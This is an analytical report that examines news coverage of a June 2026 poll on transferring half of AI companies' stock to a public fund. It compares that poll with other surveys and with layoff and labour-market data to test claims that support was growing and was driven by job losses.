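A reporter needs at least two polls from different dates, with similar questions, to show that support is growing. Verasight's survey is one poll, and its only other figure for the stock transfer, the 64%, is lower and comes from the same two days. The survey therefore can't show a rise, though other polls might.

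Cawley's headline adds the phrase "more and more". The rest closely matches what Landymore had written three days earlier, that 69% of "US employees support forcing AI companies to transfer" half of their stock "into a public wealth fund". Both writers may have drawn on CNBC's wording.

The summary line is about attitudes toward AI, and support for the stock transfer need not rise when support for AI falls. Someone who expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars has a good reason to want the public to own half of it. Verasight's figures also show a public more divided about AI than opposed to it. In June, 41% agreed that AI was having a positive impact on society, 47% were excited about what it could bring to their own lives, and 50% said it had made their daily lives easier. Landymore does cite polls in which more people than ever had a negative view of AI, so the summary line may be right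 about the trend, but that would not show that support for the stock transfer had grown.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the original facts with the wording in the coverage. The last row covers Briggs's forecast, and the other rows cover the survey.

| Original | Changed wording | Outlets that kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US adults answered | "employees": Phoenix, Tilo, Landymore, Cawley | The Next Web, TechRadar (July 13), Gizmodo, InvestmentNews |
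| A law would "require" the transfer | "forcing" or "forced": Phoenix, The Next Web, TechRadar, Landymore, Cawley | Gizmodo, InvestmentNews |
| One survey, taken once | "surge": TechRadar; "grows": InvestmentNews; "more and more": Cawley | Gizmodo |
| Job losses would be temporary | left out: The Next Web, TechRadar | Phoenix, summarizing CNBC |

The change from adults to employees probably made little difference to the number. Verasight published no separate result for people with jobs, but support among adults under 65 works out at roughly 71%, close to the 69% for everyone. The change matters more for the explanation, because readers who believe that pollsters questioned employees will naturally assume that the answers had something to do with work. Phoenix, Tilo and Landymore all mention elsewhere in their articles that the sample consisted of adults, so a careful reader could have noticed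 the difference.

"Forcing" fairly describes the bill, since companies would have to pay the tax. But it is misleading as a description of the survey, because nobody knows how many respondents would have agreed to the harsher word. Landymore's headline used an even stronger word, "seizing", and so did Phoenix's, "confiscating", though Phoenix put it in quotation marks.

Gizmodo stayed closest to the survey. It put "require" in quotation marks, printed the Sanders version of the question in full and reported its lower result. It also wrote that America was on board "if one poll is any indication", which went about as far as the evidence allowed. InvestmentNews was nearly as careful in its text, but its subheading said that public support "grows", and it described Americans as "increasingly interested" in sharing AI's gains.

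Neither of them mentioned that respondents could not answer "don't know", although a reporter could have seen this from the four answers Verasight listed under the question.

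## Whether support was rising and whether job losses explain it

No poll published by mid-July 2026 shows that support for the stock transfer was rising. The June survey appears to have been the first to ask about it, and answers to the closest older questions, about government stakes in companies generally, show no sign of an increase. The claim that job losses explain the support has more evidence. Most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, and most wanted the government to do something about it. But no pollster had published a result connecting people's own exposure to layoffs with their view of the fund.

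### Real trends in opinion about AI

Even when a pollster repeats a question word for word, a change in support counts as a trend only if it is larger than chance would produce. If Verasight asked its question again with another 850 people, the margin of error on the change would be about ±5 points, so support would have to rise from 69% to about 75% to count as a clear increase.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports such trends for other questions about AI. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Most respondents took part both times, and the wording did not change. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, an increase of between 7 and 17 points after allowing for chance.

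General opinion of AI hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within the margin of error. People had not heard more about AI either, despite months of news about layoffs.

These figures do not fit Cawley's summary line about public support for AI running out. A longer comparison fits it a little better, though the change is slow. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned about the increasing use of AI, up from 68% in a similar survey in 2023.

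### Other questions about public stakes and AI taxes

Sanders announced his plan on June 1, so pollsters had little reason to ask about a 50% stock transfer before then. When Verasight presented the 69% on June 29, it gave no earlier figure for comparison, though it had asked about related subjects. Its *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), from May, includes questions on AI and job losses and on who benefits from AI. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a list of AI policies that the firm offered people in early June.

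Other pollsters had asked about government ownership in August 2025, when the federal government took its stake in Intel. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters about stakes in private companies and then about Intel. The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll by PUP Research on the same subject. CNBC asked voters a similar question in July 2026, according to the polling newsletter Opinion Today (2026).

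Three other polls covered related ideas. The *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* from Puck, a political news company, includes a question on public ownership of infrastructure. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about taxes on AI companies. Working Families Power, an advocacy group, asked about taxing companies that replace workers with AI, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*.

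| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Napolitan News Service | 1,000 voters | Whether a significant federal stake in a private company is appropriate | 23% yes, 56% no |
| August 2025 | Napolitan News Service | The same voters | The government's stake in Intel | 43% in favor, 38% opposed |
| August 2025 | PUP Research, in The Washington Times | 600 people | Government stakes in companies | 71% agreed |
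| June 3–8, 2026 | Verasight | 1,000 adults | Which of seven AI policies to ask for | 39.9% chose an AI tax that pays a dividend |
| June 18–19, 2026 | Verasight | 1,690 adults in two halves | A law requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock | 69% in favor, or 64% with Sanders named |
| July 9–13, 2026 | Puck | 1,004 likely voters | A candidate who backs government ownership of major transportation and energy infrastructure | 21% more likely to vote for the candidate, 39% less |
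| July 2026 | CNBC, in Opinion Today | Voters | Whether federal ownership of part of US companies is appropriate | 19% yes, 49% no, 32% undecided |
| July 2026 | Data for Progress | Voters | A tax on AI companies to fund various programs | 59% to 74% in favor |
| 2026 | Working Families Power, in Common Dreams | About 2,500 working-class voters | A tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to fund help for the unemployed | 69% in favor |

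The Napolitan and CNBC questions about companies in general are the closest comparison over time. Approval was 23% in August 2025 and 19% in July 2026. The pollsters and wording differed, so the four-point drop means little, but it does not suggest a surge. Disapproval was also lower in 2026, because more people were undecided. Neither question mentioned AI, so support for a stake in AI companies could have grown without affecting these answers.

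No other pair of polls in the table can show a trend. The two from August 2025 show how much the wording matters. Napolitan News Service reported 23% approval of government stakes, and PUP Research reported 71%. Comparing the 2026 Verasight figure with Napolitan's alone would suggest that support for public ownership had tripled, while comparing it with PUP's alone would suggest that support had slipped.

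Comparing Verasight's two June surveys would be just as misleading. In early June, 39.9% of respondents ticked an AI tax that paid a dividend to all Americans, and less than two weeks later, 69% supported the stock transfer. Both the proposals and the question formats differed. In the first survey, people could tick as many of seven ideas as they liked, and the percentages add up to about 200, so the average person ticked about two. Someone who mildly liked the dividend could easily have left it blank after ticking free retraining and easier unemployment benefits. In the later survey, the same person would have had to choose between support and opposition, and would probably have chosen "somewhat support".

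The CNBC result is the hardest to reconcile with the 69%. CNBC published the layoff explanation on July 12, and by July 21 only 19% of voters in its own poll approved of federal ownership in US companies. Undecided voters explain some of the gap, but only about 28% of those who gave an opinion approved.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what voters had in mind. CNBC asked about the federal government at a time when the Trump administration was taking stakes in companies. Verasight asked about a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds more like a share for everyone than government ownership. People also tend to judge a particular case differently from a principle. In the Napolitan poll, 23% approved of government stakes in general, but 43% favored the one in Intel.

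These results are fairly good evidence that the 69% was not due to Americans coming to like public ownership in itself. In Puck's poll, 52% of likely voters had an unfavorable view of socialism and 23% had a favorable one.

### What workers expected from AI

Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one. It ran from June 11 to 16, the week before Verasight's survey. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses and lends a tablet to anyone without internet access, so its margin of error of ±2.7 points is more trustworthy than Verasight's.

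Semafor describes the poll's sponsor, Groundwork Collaborative, as a liberal group. Its spokesman, Alex Jacquez, called the results evidence of "yet another class divide". The group has an interest in showing that AI benefits the people at the top, but the question about who benefits was fair because it offered owners, workers, both equally and nobody as answers. 51% of respondents expected owners and executives to get most or all of the benefit from AI at work, 6% expected workers to, 27% expected both to benefit equally, and 14% expected nobody to benefit.

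This is a plausible reason to support the stock transfer, and it doesn't depend on layoffs. A worker who expects to keep her job but thinks shareholders will take the gains has a good reason to want to be a shareholder.

Another question in the survey is less useful. Ipsos asked people to choose between a statement that AI in workplaces frees up time from repetitive tasks and helps workers with harder ones, and a statement that it makes work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". The second got 67%, but someone who expected more pressure and no job losses would also have chosen it. Fortune (2026) reports that in a Harris Poll for the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, 69% of workers believed that AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. A person could consistently agree with both, because Harris asked about what AI can do and Ipsos asked about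 what it will do.

Workers were much less pessimistic about their own jobs. Only 6% told Ipsos that AI would replace their job. About a third thought it would improve the job, another third expected no effect, and 24% thought it would make the job harder or less satisfying.

Other pollsters found far more personal worry because they asked what might happen rather than what people expected to happen. In February and March, 41% of employed people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they worried about losing their job or some hours to AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work. The share of Americans with a personal reason to fear AI could therefore be 6% or 53%, depending on how certain the job loss must be and whose job is counted.

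According to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. Unemployed people were also more likely than employed people to think AI was harming their line of work (41% versus 27%). But people at every level of income and education were about equally likely to expect AI to make work worse.

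Verasight noted that support for the stock transfer was largely even across income and education. If people had supported it mainly out of fear for their own jobs, support should have been higher among those most exposed. Even support is more consistent with a general belief that AI is bad for workers. The layoffs could have strengthened that belief among people who were in no danger themselves.

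Ipsos also asked whether respondents knew someone who had lost a job in the previous three months, and how likely they were to lose their own. Those answers are needed to test whether layoffs explain support for a public fund, but Ipsos held them back for a later release and did not ask about such a fund.

### The remedies workers preferred

Working Families Power surveyed 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. According to The New Republic, it defined "working-class" by family income, education, type of work, homeownership and whether people had savings to live on if they lost their job. Among these voters, 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% were concerned that it could affect their own job or income, or the jobs of people close to them.

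The sponsor has a clear political interest. It partners with the Working Families Party, whose candidates were campaigning on AI and which proposed a public jobs program, as Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) describes. The party's spokesman, Ravi Mangla, called action on AI a "political layup". Some of the poll's wording was also hard to disagree with. For example, 73% accepted the statement that AI should work for working people and not just make billionaires richer.

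The ranking of the policies is more informative than their high levels of support, since any bias in the wording probably raised them all. Free training for displaced workers got 84% support, and rules making companies share AI's gains through higher pay, better benefits and shorter hours got 79%. The tax on companies that replace workers came last, at 69%. These voters feared job losses, but they were more interested in training and better pay and conditions than in taxing the companies.

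Two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people to choose between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income. Jobs were the choice of 52%, while 39% chose income and 9% had no preference (Perrigo, 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). Both groups want AI's benefits to reach more people, and the Windfall Trust studies ways to share them, including public funds. The result is a little more credible because it does not especially help anyone promoting cash payments.

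Its sample was just over 1,000 people from 60 countries, or about 17 per country, so it is weak evidence of what Americans think. But Data for Progress found a similar order among US voters. Support for a tax on AI companies was 74% when it funded job training or a jobs program, 70% when it funded unemployment insurance, and 59% when it funded a universal basic income.

If Congress used the Sanders fund to send everyone a check, the fund would be closer to a basic income than to a jobs program. Someone whose main worry was losing a job might well prefer help finding a new one to a check for $1,000 a year. This counts somewhat against job losses as the main reason for supporting the fund, though not conclusively, because people can support several remedies at once and Verasight did not mention checks. In Verasight's list of seven policies, the dividend also came slightly ahead of retraining,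 39.9% to 37.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Whether job fears change people's policy views

*Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), by Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda, found that European workers whose jobs were at greater risk from automation tended to favor more redistribution, as the layoff explanation predicts. But workers at high risk also differ from other workers in many other ways, and researchers can adjust only for the differences the survey recorded.

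An experiment avoids this problem by giving information about automation to randomly chosen participants. Baobao Zhang did this with American workers in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). The information convinced people that automation threatened jobs but did little to change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Zhang's result gives reason to doubt that reading about layoffs makes people want a public fund, but it may not apply in 2026. Many of Zhang's respondents would have had to imagine losing work to a machine, whereas by 2026 companies were naming AI in layoff announcements. The policies in Zhang's study were also less closely related to the threat. Cutting imports does not protect workers from automation, while taking stock from AI companies at least affects the companies people blame.

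Job fears also seem to have a limited effect on attitudes toward AI itself. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a paper on Latin America, cites a 2024 study by Schiavo, Businaro and Zancanaro in which anxiety about being replaced was common but did not strongly predict whether people accepted AI. Someone who accepts AI may still want to tax the companies that make it, so this is only indirect evidence about policy.

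The Annenberg surveys offer another indirect test because they report answers by age. In the June survey, support for the stock transfer was highest among people under 30. If fear of losing their own jobs were the reason, they should also have been the most worried, but among people who were working, about 33% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49 and 40% of those aged 50 to 64.

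General pessimism about jobs fits the age pattern better. In June and July, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years, compared with 50% of those 65 and over. But young people were more pessimistic about other things too. The share expecting AI to harm the environment was 67% in the youngest group and 35% in the oldest, a wider gap than for employment.

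Political party further complicates the comparison. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about their jobs or hours, and Democrats were also much more likely to support the stock transfer. The worried group would therefore contain a larger share of Democrats than the rest, and its support would be higher even if worry had no effect.

Even a strong effect of job worries might not account for the majority. If worrying about a job in the household raised a person's support by 20 points, that would be a large effect compared with what Zhang found. With 53% of Americans worried, it would add about 11 points to national support, which would otherwise have been about 58% instead of 69%. The worry would have to raise a person's support by about 36 points for national support to be only 50% without it. The milder belief that AI will reduce job opportunities, which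 72% of the June respondents held, would have to raise a person's support by about 26 points.

If a few months of layoff news made another 10% of adults worried, and each of them became 20 percentage points more likely to support the transfer, national support would rise by two points. An ordinary poll could not detect a rise that small. Layoffs may therefore have increased support slightly, but the claimed surge would require a much larger increase in worry or a much stronger effect of worry on support.

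### AI spending and data centers

None of these pollsters asked how people felt about AI companies' capital spending. Opposition to local data centers is the best available measure of the public's reaction to it, because most people do not follow companies' investment plans but may notice a data center going up nearby. The question about local data centers was also the only Annenberg question on which opinion clearly changed.

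The reasons may have little to do with jobs. In Verasight's early June survey, 54% were worried about the health effects of AI data centers. Working-class voters told Working Families Power that they were worried about utility costs, and 60% wanted to pause construction to study the effects. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on utility costs and 26% weren't sure.

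This supports a modest version of the July coverage's claim about spending. As companies built more data centers, more people objected to having them nearby, and some of those people may have concluded that the industry owed the public something. But a homeowner who is angry about her electricity bill can demand a lower one without supporting the transfer of half of OpenAI's stock, and nobody had shown that opponents of data centers were more likely to support the transfer.

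### Other reasons for supporting the stock transfer

Distrust of technology companies had grown over a longer period. In June, 52% of voters told Fox News that Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 35% had chosen Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. People who fear the companies more than the government have less reason to object to the government taking the companies' stock.

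Distrust may also help explain why so many Republicans supported the proposal. Verasight reports that in the June survey, Republicans were the group most likely to trust the government over Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, by 38% to 9%. The president was a Republican at the time, and Republicans' support for a public fund might be lower under a Democrat.

This explanation is only partly an alternative to job losses, because layoffs can cause distrust. But the Fox News figures are seven years apart, and people had other reasons to turn against technology companies in that time.

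Many people also want the rich to pay more. In Puck's poll, 61% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported higher taxes on high earners, and 20% said less likely. In the same poll, support for government ownership of infrastructure put off more voters than it attracted. The stock transfer is both a tax and a form of public ownership. Given that difference, many of the June respondents probably supported it as a tax on rich companies and gave little thought to who would vote the shares.

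The resentment behind this support was already strong before the layoffs of 2026. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, found that 64% of Americans thought things in the country were "rigged for the elite", as did 41% of Trump voters. The firm also found that 55% supported a statement that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. That statement combines a complaint about profits with one about jobs, so the result can't show which of them people cared about more.

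The argument that the public supplied the training data is harder to assess. Sanders made it central to his case, and the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens repeated it in a reply to Data for Progress, writing that "all our work went into the AI training sets". Verasight did not mention it, so it could have influenced only the respondents who thought of it themselves. None of the polls in the table tested it either.

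Well-known supporters may have made the idea seem less extreme. By mid-June, Sanders, Trump and Altman had all said the public should have some kind of stake in AI companies. Trump told reporters it would "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). A Republican who had heard Trump praise the idea might have answered yes without noticing that Verasight's version was at least ten times larger than the stakes the industry had in mind.

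Most people had probably not thought much about any of this. Only 4% of likely voters in Puck's poll named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, compared with 45% for the cost of living. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year. Schena argues that creating such a fund would require many hard choices, but Verasight asked its respondents to make only one, at no apparent cost to them.

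The most likely explanation for the 69% support is that many people knew little about the proposal and liked the idea of making rich companies share their gains. Worry about jobs probably made some of them more willing to agree, but it is a weaker explanation for the majority, because the desire to tax the rich and distrust of big companies were widespread anyway.

### A survey that could settle the question

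The cheapest useful test would be for Ipsos to put Verasight's question to the 1,533 workers it interviewed in June. Ipsos already knows which of them expected to lose their jobs and which knew someone who had lost theirs, so it could compare these workers' support for the stock transfer with that of other workers of the same age, income and party. This would show whether people exposed to layoffs were more supportive, though they might still differ in ways Ipsos had not measured.

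An experiment would give a clearer answer about whether layoffs raise support. A pollster could randomly divide a new sample into three groups and have each read a short passage before the question about stock. One passage would give facts about tech layoffs, another would describe AI companies' capital spending, and a third of the same length would cover something unrelated. Nothing else about AI or jobs should come before the question, and "don't know" should be an option. If support were higher in the layoffs group than in the other two, reading about layoffs would be the reason.

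With weighting like Verasight's, a pollster would need about 1,900 people in each group, or about 5,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. The June survey was less than a third that size. Asking at the end whether people generally prefer public or private ownership of business, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* does, would also help separate those who like public ownership in general from those who want it only for AI.

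Such an experiment could still understate the effect of the layoffs. In early June, 68% of adults told Verasight they had seen news about AI at least weekly in the past month. Many of them would already know about the layoffs, so reading one more paragraph about them might not change their minds, even if months of headlines already had.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would avoid this problem. The Annenberg center reinterviewed 93% of its spring respondents in the summer. If people who lost their jobs between interviews became more supportive of the stock transfer, while similar people who kept theirs did not, that would be strong evidence that losing a job changes opinion. But at the national rate of layoffs, only about 30 of Annenberg's 1,241 repeat respondents would have lost a job in the four months between interviews, and very few of them would have worked in tech. The panel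 would need to be at least ten times larger to test this.

Repeating the question would also test the claim that support was growing. Verasight could easily ask it again with the same wording, the same four answers and the same place in the questionnaire. Adding a "don't know" option would make the new result more informative but no longer comparable with June's, so the firm would do best to give each version to a random half of the sample.

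## Job cuts, AI spending and opinion from late July to December 2026

US tech companies announced about a third as many job cuts a month from July through November as in the first half of the year. If tech layoffs were the main reason people supported the stock transfer, support should have weakened in the autumn, or at least stopped growing. No pollster appears to have repeated Verasight's question by early December, so this prediction remains untested.

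### Announced cuts from July to November

In July, US employers announced 33,429 job cuts, the lowest monthly total in two years, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). Phoenix's headline that month said tech layoffs were intensifying, but tech companies announced 9,867 cuts in July, down from 13,037 in July 2025. The July total didn't come out until August 6, but reporters could have known that tech cuts had fallen by more than half between May and June, because Challenger had released those figures on July 1.

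The table lists the firm's monthly counts, including the September total from CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) and the November AI figure from International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). The tech and AI figures for September and October come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

| Period | All announced cuts | Technology | Technology's share | AI-attributed cuts |
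|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, monthly average | 73,934 | 23,193 | 31% | 16,957 |
| July | 33,429 | 9,867 | 30% | 10,970 |
| August | 52,881 | 6,103 | 12% | 3,462 |
| September and October together | 87,275 | 16,375 | 19% | 5,226 |
| November | 75,321 | 6,949 | 9% | 20,992 |
| January to November, total | 692,510 | 178,450 | 26% | 142,393 |

Tech still led all industries for the year, but about 78% of its announced cuts came in the first half. Its total for the year to date was 83% higher than a year earlier at the end of June, but only 16% higher at the end of November. The gap narrowed because tech companies announced 39,294 cuts from July through November, about half the number in the same months of 2025. That drop was partly because autumn 2025 was unusually heavy, with 14,000 corporate cuts announced by Amazon alone.

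Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that announced cuts across all industries through November were 41% below 2025. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 2025 total includes nearly 300,000 government cuts, most of them from the DOGE drive. Excluding government cuts, the fall is about 23%.

### Why AI-attributed cuts jumped in November

Employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can move the monthly figure this much, especially when they announce several years of cuts at once, so the increase doesn't measure how much better AI became at replacing workers.

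Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, probably accounts for a large part of the jump. In November it said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says it plans to do this through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The tracker records the full announced figure at once, so cuts the company may not make until 2029 can appear in the November 2026 count.

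Insurers also announced 5,711 cuts, the most in any month on record for their industry. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI in November included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In August he had described AI-related cutting outside tech as limited. If the change lasts, far more workers will have reason to think they could be laid off because of AI, but it came too late to help explain a poll from June.

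Even in November, employers attributed more job cuts to market and economic conditions (a third) than to AI (28%). In August, AI fell to fourth place among the reasons employers gave, behind restructuring, economic conditions and closings, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). It had been the leading reason for the previous five months.

The firm's July report also explained how it decides which job cuts to count under AI. It included Visa's 7% reduction, which the company announced as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. The firm put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because nobody had made clear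 whether the software used AI.

The Visa case shows how loose the main category is. It can include jobs cut because a company expects AI to change its work, before any system has taken over a task. Challenger also said that naming AI "can win over investors" but put off current and future employees. He said companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively, and he expected them to become more careful as regulation took shape.

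### The 312,000 projection after July

TrueUp's projection of 312,000 tech layoffs worldwide in 2026 was probably much too high. It was based on a steady 856 job cuts a day, but the pace had slowed before TechRadar published the projection. TrueUp had counted more than 135,700 layoffs by mid-May, according to CFO Brew, and 166,000 by mid-July, an average of about 500 a day over those two months.

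At 500 layoffs a day, 2026 would end with about 252,000, slightly more than the 246,000 TrueUp counted in 2025. If the worldwide pace instead fell as steeply as the US pace did, to about a third of its first-half level, the total would be around 216,000, fewer than in 2025. For the total to reach 312,000, tech companies would have needed to cut another 146,000 jobs after July 13, slightly more than US tech companies announced in the first half.

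Both estimates are rough, because a single round of layoffs the size of Oracle's would add 30,000 job cuts. Large tech employers outside the United States could also have cut more heavily than American ones.

### Few layoffs, but little hiring

The official count of layoffs across the whole economy also shows no surge. US employers laid off or discharged 12.1 million people from January through July, 1.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?*. The cuts tech companies announced over those seven months equal about 1.2% of that total.

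In early December, new applications for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades, according to Horsley and Martin's *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (2026). But the same week, Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, from 4.1% to 4%.

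These figures are compatible because employment can shrink without many layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave. Challenger had noticed something similar in August, when companies announced more hiring than a year earlier but did not seem to be filling the positions quickly. Job seekers could have a hard time even though people with jobs were fairly safe. This matters for the July explanation because layoff counts don't include people who were never hired, most of whom are young.

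### Research on AI and young workers

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found the largest effect on young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks.

The 19% is a gap in employment between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment among the peers had grown by 5%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen by about 15%. Companies could have produced the gap by laying off junior staff, or simply by hiring fewer graduates as older cohorts moved up.

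A large gap for one age group can coexist with almost no change in total employment. Suppose that one in ten workers in an occupation is between 22 and 25. If employment in that age group falls by 19% and nobody else is affected, the occupation loses only about 2% of its workers. The percentage loss across the whole economy would be smaller still, because most jobs are less exposed.

In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. French employers seem to have adjusted mainly by offering fewer permanent jobs to newcomers, which layoff counts don't include.

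According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If employers are hiring fewer young programmers and fewer young kitchen staff, a weak economy is a likelier cause than AI. The Stanford and French comparisons only partly rule out this explanation. A general slump should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit tech and other office work especially hard in the same period.

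So AI has probably left some young people without jobs, at least in the United States and France, but none of the three studies found mass unemployment. By October, parts of the trade press shared this view. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said that labor data did not support employers' claims.

The research offers a better job-related explanation for the June result than tech layoffs do. Support for the stock transfer was highest among adults under 30, the group with the clearest evidence of harm. Young people who can't find work can have a grievance against AI companies without ever having been laid off. But the June survey did not identify people who were looking for work, and working adults under 30 were less worried about losing their jobs to AI than those aged 30 to 49. The explanation would therefore have to depend on young people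 who had not yet found a job, or on their friends.

### The autumn fall in AI stocks

The July coverage described companies spending record sums on AI while they cut staff. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone had planned about $710 billion of capital spending for 2026. Laid-off workers could complain that the money was going to machines instead of people. By autumn, investors were objecting too, because they feared that the companies would never earn the money back.

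On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what returns it would bring. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

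Chipmakers did worse than the market as a whole. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, Xinhua reported. That was slightly lower than after the November 5 drop.

The concern about financing was reasonable. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen almost to zero by the spring, and Oracle was already borrowing tens of billions of dollars a year. A company that borrows to build data centers, rather than paying for them out of profits, has to keep lenders confident until the data centers succeed, and falling share prices make that harder.

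If the Sanders fund had lost 12%, as the Nasdaq did, the promised $1,000 or so a person would have fallen to about $906. A 25% loss, like the chip index's, would have cut it to about $772. These figures are illustrations, because Sanders's office based its estimate on June prices and some of the stocks may have risen between June and October.

The fall could have pushed opinion either way. By December, people who wanted the fund because AI companies were getting rich had less to gain from it. Those who wanted the public to have a vote in how the companies behave had no reason to change their minds, and might even have seen the losses as proof that supervision was needed.

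### The August survey on access to AI investment

In late August, DealMaker, which sells technology for raising money from individual investors, surveyed more than 2,000 US adults about AI and wealth. It found that 67% wanted anyone who wishes to invest in AI's growth to be able to do so (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains*), a figure very close to Verasight's.

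DealMaker asked whether people should be free to buy stock with their own money. This is very different from the stock transfer, which is meant to benefit everyone without their paying anything. Under DealMaker's proposal, companies would not have to give up anything, and people with no savings would get nothing. Both a Sanders supporter and a libertarian who regards the Sanders bill as theft could agree with DealMaker's statement. Few people seem likely to object to it, so 67% looks rather low.

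The age pattern confirms that the two surveys measured different attitudes.

| Question | Youngest group | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Stock transfer, "a Senator" (Verasight, June) | 81% of those under 30 | 62% |
| Wider access to AI investment (DealMaker, August) | 55% of Generation Z | nearly 78% |

Older people were the most enthusiastic about being allowed to invest and the least enthusiastic about the stock transfer. The simplest explanation is that they have more money, so the right to buy shares is worth more to them and a free share is worth less. Americans aged 65 and over hold about $85 trillion in assets, while Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, holds about $6 trillion.

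The DealMaker survey suggested another reason, that young people may be skeptical because they are starting work while AI disrupts the job market. This is possible and would be consistent with the Stanford results, but DealMaker's figures can't distinguish young people who resent AI companies from those who have little savings.

Only 36% of respondents said they would invest in OpenAI before it sold shares to the public, given the chance, so at least 31 of the 67 percentage points of support for access came from people who did not say they would invest. They may have supported access as a matter of fairness, or thought OpenAI was a bad buy. In the same survey, 63% thought everyday investors risked paying inflated prices for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic after insiders had taken most of the gains.

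The answers about inequality are more useful than the 67% figure for understanding the June result. Sixty-three percent expected AI to worsen economic inequality in the United States, and 58% said that AI's contribution to inequality was already affecting their opinion of the biggest AI companies. This fits the view that many people supported the stock transfer because they wanted rich companies to share their gains. DealMaker has an interest in these answers, since its business depends on ordinary people wanting to buy into private companies. Some of the questions also invited agreement. In one, 57% agreed that companies were harming the economy by staying private for longer and then selling shares at valuations of several trillion dollars.

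Randall's article repeats a mistake from the July coverage. It says a "growing majority" think worse of AI companies because of the concentration of wealth, but gives only one figure from one survey.

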